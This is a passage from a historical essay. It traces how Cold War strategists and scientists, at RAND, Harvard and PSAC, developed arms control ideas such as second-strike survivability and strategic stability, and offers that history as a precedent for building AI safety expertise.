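# The Cold War arms control expert community as a precedent for AI safety capacity

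## The nuclear problem after 1945 and the experts who worked on it

Between 1946 and 1972 a few hundred strategists and scientists, most of them American, worked out the ideas behind the first agreements to limit nuclear weapons. A number of them later helped the United States negotiate those agreements with the Soviet Union. They worked at research institutes and universities, on government advisory panels and at international conferences of scientists. Their subject was arms control, meaning limits on weapons, agreed between rivals or adopted by one side alone, that would make war less likely or less destructive while both sides stayed armed. People who work on AI governance study the case because this community seems to have built its expertise before governments urgently needed it.

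### The bomb and the Baruch Plan

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more that August. Some scientists had already concluded that the American monopoly would be short. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Roosevelt of a coming arms race, and that September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, predicted that other countries could catch up within four years. Bohr and Bush both wanted "international control", the regulation of atomic weapons and the materials for them by an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces a series of such proposals through 1945 and 1946.

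A board of five consultants to the State Department wrote the most detailed early plan for international control of atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the federal Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired it, and Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project, set its direction. The consultants did not believe that inspectors alone could police national atomic industries. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the uranium mines, run every plant that could feed a weapons programme and do its own research, including on weapons. As Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its account of the report, an authority that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a threat. The consultants also wanted to spread the dangerous plants among countries, so that no government would be far behind if the arrangement collapsed.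 They planned to supply national power stations with "denatured" material, which specialists of the time wrongly thought nobody could turn into a bomb.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan at the United Nations. Baruch kept the Authority but returned mining and refining to private industry and added penalties. The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of Moscow, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Baruch demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet raw materials, with the United States surrendering its bombs only in later stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have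 stopped the process partway after giving up very little.

Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would ban the bomb, destroy every existing one within three months, and only then consider how to ensure compliance. He refused any weakening of the veto. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so each side was asking the other to move first. Neither changed its position in the next six months. On 31 December ten delegations voted for Baruch's plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed.

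The evidence suggests that the talks failed for reasons other than Baruch's clause on the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that the clause was probably worthless in practice, because the only real sanction against a great power that cheated would have been war. They judge that several causes would each have been enough to make the talks fail. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, and Soviet work on a bomb continued throughout. Historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American one, so Soviet motives are less well established. Any later effort at control would have to work between two governments that distrusted each other and both intended to keep nuclear weapons.

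### From bombers to missiles

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, surprising most American planners. The United States tested the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the two arsenals grew from fewer than 20 weapons in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Officials came to fear a surprise attack for reasons beyond the growth in numbers. While only one country had the bomb, no other nuclear force could destroy its arsenal. Once two countries had it, each could hope to destroy the other's bombers on the ground, and in the 1950s those bombers were parked in large groups on a modest number of airfields. The hydrogen bomb then made accuracy less important, because it could miss by a wide margin and still wreck an airfield.

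In 1953, after a military report warned of a significant chance of a surprise nuclear attack, President Eisenhower turned to James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Killian gathered 42 scientists and engineers, who held 307 meetings with defence and intelligence organisations between September 1954 and February 1955, according to MIT AeroAstro's *How MIT's 10th president shaped the Cold War*. Their report divided the coming years into four periods. At first the United States would have the stronger offensive force but be vulnerable to surprise attack. Its lead would then grow before narrowing, and within about a decade the United States and the Soviet Union would enter a period when an attack by either would destroy both. Killian's group thought this last period so dangerous that the country should pursue every promising technology to postpone it.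 A few years later, arms controllers largely accepted this situation and asked how the two countries could avoid war in it.

The nuclear problem became more urgent in August 1957, when the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based rocket able to reach the other superpower. TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) stated that rockets could now reach any region of the globe without bombers, which air defences could shoot down. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, followed in October. A bomber took hours to cross the Arctic and radar could follow it for much of the way, whereas a missile would arrive in about half an hour and neither country had a working defence against one.

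### Striking first and striking second

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation whose harm to the attacker would outweigh anything he could gain. The idea is nearly as old as the bomb. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that until 1945 the American military had existed chiefly to win wars: "From now on, its chief purpose must be to avert them." The political scientist Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, calls this probably the most quoted sentence in the field of national security.

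In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued that a country deters a nuclear attack with the part of its force that would survive the attack and still reach its targets. He was challenging the assumption, held by most commentators by the late 1950s, that any two countries with nuclear weapons would deter each other automatically. A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's weapons before he can use them, and a second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after one.

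Wohlstetter's best illustration came from the journalist Richard Rovere. Rovere had written that a Russian attack would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. He assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even if the bombers were at ten different places, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the missiles aimed at it.

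Wohlstetter argued that a retaliatory force must meet six requirements. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the defending fighters and missiles, and destroy a target that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. An attacker can study all six in advance and choose when to strike. Having more weapons helps only to a limited extent with any of these requirements, so Wohlstetter thought the American habit of answering each Soviet advance with more bombers and rockets failed to address the main problem.

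Counterforce is the practice of aiming at the enemy's weapons rather than at his cities. Its moral appeal is obvious, and William Borden, an early advocate, predicted in 1946 that nuclear rivals would spare each other's cities and fight over military installations. But a force that can destroy the enemy's missiles also gives him a reason to fire them before he loses them. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, the Harvard economist Thomas Schelling (1960) concluded that weapons that can only kill civilians may be safer to own, since they tempt neither side to strike first. He compared two such forces to an exchange of hostages. The concept of strategic stability grew out of this worry about the temptation to strike first in a crisis.

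In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) questioned whether deterrence was so easy that the United States needed only to aim at cities and guarantee small damage to them. They gave ten million Russian dead as an example of small damage.

If the danger lay in vulnerable weapons as much as in the number of weapons, then rivals had something to negotiate about while remaining rivals. The standard statement of this idea is Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They wrote that the two sides in a military rivalry share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in holding down the costs and risks of the competition, and in limiting the violence if war comes. In *Defining Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon, a veteran of the field, calls theirs the most widely used definition of arms control.

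Disarmament, by contrast, aims to reduce weapons toward zero. Gromyko's 1946 proposal was a disarmament plan, and Baruch's would also have led to disarmament in its final stage. Arms control, as Schelling understood it, did not have to remove any weapons and could even call for new ones if they were harder to destroy on the ground. According to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament*, committed disarmers thought this kind of arms control was an illusion and kept demanding general and complete disarmament.

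### The agreements

The community's ideas bore on four agreements, two from 1963 and two from 1972.

- The hotline agreement of 20 June 1963 set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward".
- The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, the National Archives summary explains, as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders.
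- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 26 May 1972 restricted defences against missiles. The Department of State outline gives the terms: two defended areas in each country, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each.
- The Interim Agreement of the same month froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines at roughly existing levels. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a holding action, meant to last five years while the two sides negotiated something fuller.

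The last two, the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement, came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969. None of the four obliged either country to dismantle a warhead. The ABM Treaty limited defences, which must have seemed perverse to anyone who had not followed the argument about second strikes. An interceptor that protects a country against attack also protects it against retaliation. A government that had struck first and destroyed most of the enemy's missiles might hope to stop the few that remained, so a nationwide shield could look to the other side like preparation for an attack. The Interim Agreement left a gap because it counted launchers rather than warheads, and by 1972 American engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target.

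### The experts

The people who developed these ideas belonged to several overlapping groups. The RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, California, funded mainly by Air Force contracts, employed Wohlstetter and studied how easily an enemy could destroy American bombers and missiles on the ground. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Schelling and others at Harvard's Center for International Affairs met with physicists and engineers from MIT. Scientists with security clearances advised officials in private, mainly through the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which served the White House from 1957. Its eighteen original members included Killian and the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi. The Pugwash conferences, first held in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, brought together scientists from the two blocs outside official channels. The Soviet participants came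 largely from the Academy of Sciences, and from 1965 some of them also met with a smaller American group led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty.

Political scientists call a network of this sort an epistemic community. Peter Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a practical project. Haas expected such groups to matter most when officials face uncertainty because the results of a choice depend heavily on what other governments do and nobody can estimate those results well. Officials then want an explanation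 of the processes involved, which neither raw data nor guesses about an opponent's intentions will give them.

Nuclear strategy met that condition about as well as any subject could, since nobody had fought a war between two nuclear powers and officials had only theories to go on. The arms controllers fit the four criteria reasonably well. Their first priority was avoiding nuclear war, they believed that vulnerable weapons invite attack, many of them trusted explicit calculation over military experience, and they worked toward agreements and safer ways of basing weapons. They were less unified than the definition suggests, though. Adler, who argues that their ideas became the seed of the ABM Treaty, describes them as several factions that found common ground against shared rivals, and some of the scientists among them would have preferred disarmament and backed arms control only as a temporary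 measure.

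## The RAND Corporation, 1946 to 1960

The RAND Corporation began as a contract between the Army Air Forces and the Douglas Aircraft Company of Santa Monica. Civilian scientists had worked on radar, bombing tactics and submarine hunting for the armed forces during the Second World War, and in 1945 most of them were going back to their universities. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep some of them working on military problems. He set aside $10 million of unspent research money, and in March 1946 Douglas took on Project RAND, short for "research and development", to study intercontinental air warfare and recommend the best weapons and methods for it.

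### The terms of the contract

The founders gave the project considerable freedom. Researchers could study almost anything that concerned the Air Force, with an emphasis on long-term problems, and chose their own subjects as far as possible. The Air Force gave them access to its operations, plans and intelligence without requiring them to defend its doctrine. *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a volume of essays by RAND's own staff, calls this a partnership of trust, although several of the essays also describe quarrels. The first assignment, a design for a "world-circling spaceship", had a three-week deadline. Few people noticed the report until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik eleven years later.

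RAND's position inside Douglas was awkward because it advised on aircraft and Douglas sold them. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, also mentions strain between this kind of research and the company's product-oriented culture. Frank Collbohm, the Douglas engineer who ran the project, and his backers incorporated RAND as an independent nonprofit on 14 May 1948, and Douglas transferred the contract to it on 1 November, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*.

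RAND had 225 employees and a budget of $3.5 million in 1948. By 1962 it had 1,100 employees and a budget of more than $20 million, about three times the 1948 budget after inflation. Administrators accounted for much of the growth. By Watts's figures, researchers' share of the staff fell from 51 per cent in 1951 to 39 per cent in 1963.

Most of the first recruits were engineers and mathematicians from the aircraft industry. The mathematician Warren Weaver, who had directed wartime research on bombing and gunnery, wanted them to measure "military worth", meaning how much a weapon or tactic contributed to the result for what it cost. Because physicists had no training in questions of value, Collbohm called a conference of social scientists in New York in September 1947. The next year he added departments of economics, under Charles Hitch, and social science, under Hans Speier, to the existing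 departments of mathematics, aircraft, missiles, nuclear physics and electronics. John Williams, who led the mathematicians, wanted the new headquarters laid out around a lattice of patios so that people from different departments would run into one another.

Freedom of research also helped RAND recruit. In *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview with Schneider, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, describes it as partly a way to attract clever people, who managers hoped would then work on practical problems. Some staff felt such urgency that they declined a pension, because they expected to die in a nuclear war before they could draw it. The disciplines mixed less as the staff grew. By 1960 people were already complaining that, with a thousand colleagues, economists could just have lunch with other economists.

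### The first systems analyses

Wartime operations researchers had mostly studied how to get more out of existing equipment, for instance how to route convoys past submarines. RAND's analysts wanted to choose among forces that nobody had yet built, for use against an enemy who would adapt. The mathematician Edwin Paxson called this broader method "systems analysis". An analyst defines an objective, lists ways of achieving it, works out the cost and likely performance of each whole system (aircraft, bases, crews, supplies and defences together), and compares the systems under varying assumptions about the enemy.

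Two early studies went very differently because they used different measures for comparison. James Lipp, an aeronautical engineer, led one on defending the United States against air attack, which RAND reissued in revised form in February 1948. His group declined to design a defence. They reasoned that a single atomic bomb could destroy a city, so even a defence that stopped nine bombers in ten would allow a catastrophe, and that American law and tradition ruled out a preventive war. They thought the country would have to rely mainly on keeping its own atomic forces ready at all times, and that extra money would do more good spent on intelligence.

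In a study of strategic bombing that he finished in 1950, Paxson tried to model an entire atomic campaign mathematically and find the combination of bombs and aircraft that did the most damage to Soviet targets per unit of cost. When he and Edward Quade modelled duels between bombers and fighters, their theoretical results for the fighters differed from wartime experience by a factor of thirty. His ratio of damage to cost also favoured slower, cheaper turboprop aircraft over the jets that the Air Force wanted, and the Air Force rejected his recommendations, rightly in Watts's view. RAND's economists concluded that a ratio can look rigorous and still be the wrong thing to maximise. They called this "the criterion problem", and nobody has found a general solution to it.

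### The question about bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help it choose sites for overseas bomber bases. Its main bomber, the B-47, could hit targets only about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, so it needed bases near the Soviet Union. Air Force planners expected a list of locations from which the bombers could do the most damage. RAND essayist Carl Builder writes that the planners assumed they would have enough warning to launch before Soviet bombs arrived.

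Wohlstetter, who had trained as a mathematical logician, worked on the problem with Fred Hoffman, Henry Rowen and Robert Lutz. The original question was where the bases should go. They asked instead which combination of bases, tankers and defences would let the bombers destroy the most targets for a given cost after Soviet aircraft had attacked the bases. Wohlstetter later insisted in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958) that reframing a question this way was a harder part of systems analysis than building models.

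The final report, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954), in *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, covers the force that the Air Force planned for 1956 to 1961: about 1,600 B-47s and their reconnaissance versions, some 300 older heavy bombers, and 720 tankers. In peacetime most of the bombers would sit on 30 American bases. On the outbreak of war nearly all the B-47s that were ready for combat would move to a network of about 70 bases overseas, half of them for continuous operation. The team compared this plan with four other systems:

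| System | How it works in wartime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Bombers live close to Soviet territory, with better defences than the Air Force had planned | Middling cost if the Soviet Union uses 30 bombs against the bases, very high cost if it uses 120 |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Bombers live further back, but still overseas | The worst result, with heavy refuelling costs as well as heavy losses on the ground |
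| American bases with refuelling in the air | Tankers carry the fuel to the bombers | About 3.2 times the cost of ground refuelling for the same campaign |
| American bases with refuelling on the ground | Bombers live at home and stop briefly overseas for fuel | The lowest cost at either level of Soviet attack |

### Costs and surviving bombers

The team began with four distances: from the base to its targets, to the best places to enter Soviet air defences, to supplies in the United States, and to the airfields Soviet bombers would come from. Moving a base closer to its targets saves fuel and tankers but also makes the base easier to attack.

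They then calculated the cost of operating at each distance. A B-47 force that used tankers to reach targets 3,600 nautical miles away cost three times as much as one operating within its normal radius. At 5,200 miles it cost ten times as much, because each additional tanker extended the bombers' reach by less than the one before. Keeping a wing of bombers permanently overseas raised its peacetime cost by more than half. Using a refuelling stop with modern runways and fast pumps raised the cost of a wing over three years by about 15 per cent, not counting the stop's defences and any damage it might suffer.

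The RAND team then estimated that a Soviet attack on American bases with 120 atomic bombs would destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers, given the defences planned for 1956. If the crews had enough warning to fly the bombers away, the loss would fall below 20 per cent. Eighteen of the thirty American bases were so near the coasts or the Canadian border that they would get less than two hours' warning, and some would get less than one. The team wanted an evacuation to start automatically when a continuous statistical count of unidentified aircraft on radar reached a set threshold. The threshold would be low enough for false alarms to exercise the crews two or three times a year.

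Evacuation was impossible for most overseas bases. One 40-kiloton bomb, nearly three times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would wreck between 80 per cent and almost all of the aircraft in the open on a typical base. With better radar, more interceptors and more widely spaced parking, the Air Force would pay 30 per cent more for each bomber it bought but 35 per cent less for each bomber that survived to fight. The saving held only while the Soviet attack stayed small, and the Soviet Union could respond to a doubling of bases by doubling its bombs.

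The ground-refuelled system avoided this problem because the bombers were usually away from the bases near the enemy. They would spend two or three hours there refuelling, at irregular times, and there would be more bases than the traffic needed. The Air Force could use dummy aircraft and feints to get the Soviet Union to waste bombs on empty runways. Even a well-timed attack would catch only a small part of the force.

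The team compared the systems by calculating what each would have to spend to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets. They had to answer a serious argument for forward bases, which their own members Wohlstetter and Rowen had made in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (1952). Bombers operating from overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes as the same force flying from home. But money spent on base defences, supply lines and aircraft lost on the ground could not be spent on bombers that reached their targets. Even if a bomber overseas flew twice as often as one at home, the home force with ground refuelling destroyed targets faster on the same budget.

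They also ran the comparison in reverse, giving each system the same $40 billion, and the gaps between the systems widened. Soviet defenders could shoot at only so many bombers at once, so each bomber beyond that number was worth more than the last. Another test assumed that commanders had prepared for one level of Soviet attack and met a stronger one, and the preferred system lost the least from the mistake.

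### Persuading the Air Force

According to a later RAND study, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked the team to speed up in 1952, and they finished the first phase in 1953. They put out a short staff report and briefed officers throughout the Air Staff and the commands, giving 92 briefings by the usual count. Many officers disliked the advice because it implied that the existing plan would lose most of the bombers on the ground. Builder writes that the researchers did not endear themselves by pressing so hard.

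Although the study became famous, it is unclear how much of it the Air Force adopted, or when. Wohlstetter and colleagues noted in April 1954 that the Air Force had already begun to move away from relying solely on overseas operation, and was planning to fly some B-47 wings from the United States through refuelling bases. They attributed such changes to the growing Soviet stockpile, which officers could see without RAND's help. In the RAND volume, however, the analyst James Digby says that the Air Force resisted the recommendations and heeded them only around 1960, when Rowen argued for putting the new Atlas missile in underground silos. Both accounts could be right if the Air Force changed its basing plan fairly quickly but did not accept until the missile age the general principle that planners should judge a force by what survives an attack.

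The team found that relying mainly on air refuelling would be far too expensive, and their preferred system needed slightly fewer tankers than the Air Force already planned to buy. Later accounts have misstated this advice. Builder, for example, says that the plan would have made the Air Force rely more on long-range bombers and aerial tankers. The Air Force nevertheless bought the long-range B-52 and a jet tanker in large numbers during the later 1950s, and so came to depend on air refuelling much more than the team had recommended.

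Missiles soon undercut part of the analysis. Evacuation works against bombers because radar can give an hour or two of warning, but an intercontinental missile would arrive with almost none. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, concluded that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against such a missile. They began to look at other ways of protecting the force, which led to the work on missile silos. RAND also used the bomber study for teaching. It is the case history in Quade (1964), *Analysis for Military Decisions*, a book of lectures for officers and officials.

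### The size of the Soviet threat

Critics have objected that the team credited the Soviet Union with an attack it could not have made. The team assumed that the attack would include 200 or 400 Tu-4s, copies of the American B-29 and the principal Soviet long-range bomber in its calculations. Watts gives the Tu-4's combat radius as about 820 nautical miles, too short to reach any target in the continental United States and return, even from the far east of Siberia. He adds that from the Kola Peninsula, in the Soviet north-west, it could not have reached the north-eastern states even on a one-way flight.

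Wohlstetter and his colleagues knew that the Tu-4 could not make the round trip. They assumed Soviet bombers would fly one-way missions and refuel in flight, and they acknowledged that they had no reliable knowledge of what Soviet forces would be like in 1956. In their defence, they were choosing bases for the years up to 1961, and by the mid-1950s the Soviet Union was beginning to field bombers that could reach the north-eastern United States and return. They also recommended the system whose performance depended least on the size of the Soviet force, and they said that operating from overseas would look better if Soviet strength proved much smaller than expected and American officials knew this for certain.

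The objection weakens the figure of 75 to 85 per cent for bombers lost on American bases much more than it weakens the case against overseas operating bases. All of the overseas bases lay within the unrefuelled range of Soviet medium bombers, and a third were within reach of light ones. A separate weakness is that the team assumed a Soviet attack and calculated its results without considering how likely Soviet leaders were to order one. Planners who leave out that political question tend to prepare for the worst attack that is physically possible. RAND's analysts continued this habit in the later dispute over a supposed Soviet lead in missiles.

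Some officers thought Wohlstetter undervalued overseas bases. In his reply to a General Smith, printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he called the bases indispensable and said he had dealt with only one of their functions, supporting the strategic deterrent force.

### Strategists and game theorists

RAND's other strategists used the base study as a starting point. Bernard Brodie, who joined in 1951, had already written that the military's main purpose was now to avert wars. In *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), he traced the doctrine of strategic bombing back to the Italian general Giulio Douhet, who believed in the 1920s that bombing alone could win wars. Brodie thought nuclear weapons had made bombing as destructive as Douhet expected, but had also made the idea of victory meaningless. He rejected preventive war and wanted the government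 to spend heavily on protecting the retaliatory force. He was not a modeller, and he came to distrust colleagues who treated strategy as a branch of economics.

Herman Kahn, a physicist, studied what would happen if deterrence failed. He led a RAND study of civil defence in the late 1950s and published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960. Kahn argued that there was a real difference between a war that killed ten million Americans and one that killed a hundred million, and that with shelters and advance planning the country could recover from many wars that people called the end of civilisation. He also believed that the United States could not protect Western Europe unless Moscow thought the Americans might respond to an invasion by striking first, which required some ability to limit the damage from Soviet retaliation.

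William Kaufmann worked on how a nuclear war might be fought. In 1959 and 1960 he turned his part of a large Air Force study into a briefing on counterforce. He proposed that American forces attack Soviet bombers and missiles, spare Soviet cities at first, and keep a reserve to threaten those cities. Kaufmann later advised the Defense Department under Robert McNamara.

The mathematicians supplied game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann, one of its founders, was a RAND consultant, and much of the early work dealt with zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A duel between a bomber and a fighter fits that description fairly well. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised a game that was not zero-sum, which became known as the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the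 other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It was an obvious model for an arms race, although it does not show how to end one. Andrew Marshall, a RAND economist who later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, gave game theory little credit. As Matheny recalled to Schneider, Marshall thought RAND's most important new method was war gaming, in which officials played out a crisis and found that their assumptions did not hold.

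Thomas Schelling visited RAND in 1957 and returned for a longer stay in 1958. He already had a theory of bargaining, drawn partly from his work on trade and foreign aid negotiations. At RAND he learned in detail how nuclear forces operated, both from Wohlstetter's group and from classified work that an ordinary university economist could not have seen. He also adopted the group's view that the danger of surprise attack comes from weapons that cannot survive one. Most of RAND's game theorists had worked on pure conflict, but Schelling saw that two governments might each attack only because they feared the other was about to.

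### Superiority and limits

By 1960 almost everyone at RAND accepted that vulnerable forces were dangerous, but they disagreed on what to do about the Soviet side of the problem. Adler traces two camps to this premise, one that sought superiority over the Soviet Union and another that sought limits on both countries' forces.

Kahn and Kaufmann were closest to the view that the United States should be able to destroy Soviet forces on the ground. They reasoned that a force vulnerable to such an attack is useless for retaliation, so this ability would restrain Soviet leaders in a crisis and save American lives in a war. This view called for accurate missiles in large numbers, shelters, and eventually missile defences. Schelling worried that the ability to strike Soviet forces this way would tempt Soviet commanders to fire first, and concluded that Americans should want Soviet weapons to be as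 safe from attack as their own.

The 1954 base study had already raised a problem for the first camp. Wohlstetter and colleagues considered whether the Air Force could protect its overseas bases by destroying the Soviet bomber force early in the war. They thought not, because the Soviet Union could protect its bombers with the same methods they were recommending to the Air Force: bases deep inside its own radar network, evacuation on warning, and northern airfields used only for staging. American planners also had incomplete information about where the Soviet airfields were. American bombers would have destroyed the main industrial targets before they made much progress against the Soviet bomber force.

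Advocates of superiority could answer that the Soviet Union had not yet taken these precautions, and that better reconnaissance and more accurate weapons might keep the United States ahead. Calculations of how many bombers would survive per dollar could not settle whether this hope was sensible or would start an endless race, because that depended on how the Soviet Union behaved. RAND's main client was the Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles, so the case for superiority had a more receptive audience at RAND. Schelling continued to argue for limits after he moved to Harvard.

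## How strategists and scientists worked out arms control, 1958 to 1961

By early 1958 the Air Force's main answer to surprise attack was creating a risk of accidental war. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, had begun placing up to a third of it on fifteen-minute alert. Under the "fail-safe" procedure that Wohlstetter had proposed, bombers that took off on a warning would fly to a fixed point and continue only if they received a further order. Wohlstetter accepted that crews would respond to false alarms, because a force that ignored ambiguous warnings might also ignore a real attack. When Power described the procedure to the National Security Council that April, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked whether the Soviets might mistake the flights for an attack and launch their own weapons. Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, made much the same point in public,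 asking reporters to imagine American bombers, launched by mistake, meeting Soviet ones over the Arctic, with each side concluding that the other had started a war.

Schelling was in London that spring, on leave from Yale. According to the historian Benjamin Wilson's *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (2019), he combined these worries into one idea. Most strategists thought of deterrence as dissuading an enemy from a deliberate attack. Schelling thought a deliberate nuclear war was unlikely, because its costs would far exceed any gain, and he saw a war that neither side wanted as the harder problem.

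### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could end up attacking each other even if both understood their predicament. He began with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

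*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) illustrates this with numbers. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and suffering a surprise attack minus 0.5. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. If a government would never attack by mistake but thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its enemy will, waiting is worth 0.7 to it on average and attacking 0.4, so it waits. If it puts the chance at 60 per cent, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so it attacks, although it would still rather have peace. The enemy can do the same calculation, so it attacks too.

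With these payoffs the decision changes at 50 per cent. If the attacker gained only 0.1 from a surprise attack and the victim lost only 0.1, the decision would not change until 90 per cent. Two governments can therefore tolerate much more suspicion when there is less to gain from striking first. In 1958 Schelling concluded from this that a country can benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, because an enemy who is hard to surprise has less to fear. He compared this to one business partner buying the other a padlock for their joint vault.

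But the game did not produce the spiral of fear he was looking for. Below the threshold, each side's worry about the other's worry changed nothing, and above it war was certain. So he tried a second model, based on warning systems. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and on a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that grows more afraid will react on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its enemy will notice and start reacting on weaker evidence too.

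Suppose each percentage point added to one side's chance of a mistaken attack adds half a point to the other side's. A scare that adds one point to the American figure then adds half a point to the Soviet one, which adds a quarter of a point to the American one, and so on. The increases shrink, and the American figure ends up one and a third points above where it began. If each side instead responded with 1.2 points for every point, each increase would be larger than the last, pushing both sides toward war. Schelling called the system stable when the product of the two response rates is less than 1.

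The second model has a weak foundation because each side in it keeps adjusting to the other without ever expecting the other to adjust in return. William Fellner, one of Schelling's teachers, had warned that a similar assumption made an old economic model of two competing firms incoherent. But strategists mostly adopted the second model's conclusion and forgot its equations, which they may never have studied.

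### What survives a first strike

Schelling's 1958 paper contained almost nothing about how to protect weapons. He learned about that at RAND later that year, and his chapter on surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* combines what he learned with the ideas in the paper. The arms controllers used "strategic stability" to mean that neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. This depends on how many weapons would survive an attack.

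In a hypothetical case, two countries each have 100 single-warhead missiles. One country fires all 100, aiming one at each of the enemy's missiles.

| Where the victim keeps its missiles | Chance that one attacking missile destroys its target | Missiles left to retaliate | Missiles that would get through a defence stopping 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open launch pads | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| Hardened silos | 0.2 | 80 | 8 |

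If two countries each have 100 missiles on open pads, the one that waits to be attacked loses 90 of them. In a crisis, both governments therefore have a reason to fire first, and each knows that the other does too. If the missiles are in silos, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys only 20 and then faces the other 80 with none left. A commander who sees an ambiguous radar signal can therefore wait to find out what it is.

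If the attacker also has a defence that stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles, only 8 of the 80 survivors get through. That is fewer than the 10 that would have arrived from open pads with no defence, so the defence cancels the benefit of the silos. The victim would need 800 survivors to land 80 missiles again, so it would probably start building more. Under the theory, both sides should therefore protect their missiles, and neither should build a nationwide missile defence.

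The argument does not apply to interceptors around missile silos, which allow more missiles to survive an attack and retaliate. Schelling thought that a defence of Chicago with an even chance of stopping a large bomb was discouraging, whereas a defence that saved a large fraction of the retaliatory force might be more than enough to deter an attack. He also pointed out that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

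Schelling also argued that larger forces can be safer than small ones. If a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its enemy, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, then an enemy facing 200 missiles needs just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. An enemy facing 400 needs more than 800, and one facing 800 needs more than 2,400. Cheating on an agreement therefore becomes harder as the permitted numbers rise, and a government that falls a little behind has less reason to panic. He called this example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races, but it did show that cutting weapons could, in some cases, make war more likely.

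Submarines were Schelling's best practical example. The American Navy was urgently looking for ways to find Soviet submarines, and he agreed that it had to try. But he thought Americans should hope the problem had no solution for either side, because a country whose missile submarines can't be found has no need to fire first. He wanted Soviet weapons to be safe from attack too, so he suggested that the United States should perhaps not even wish to be the only country with such submarines.

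### The Geneva conference on surprise attack

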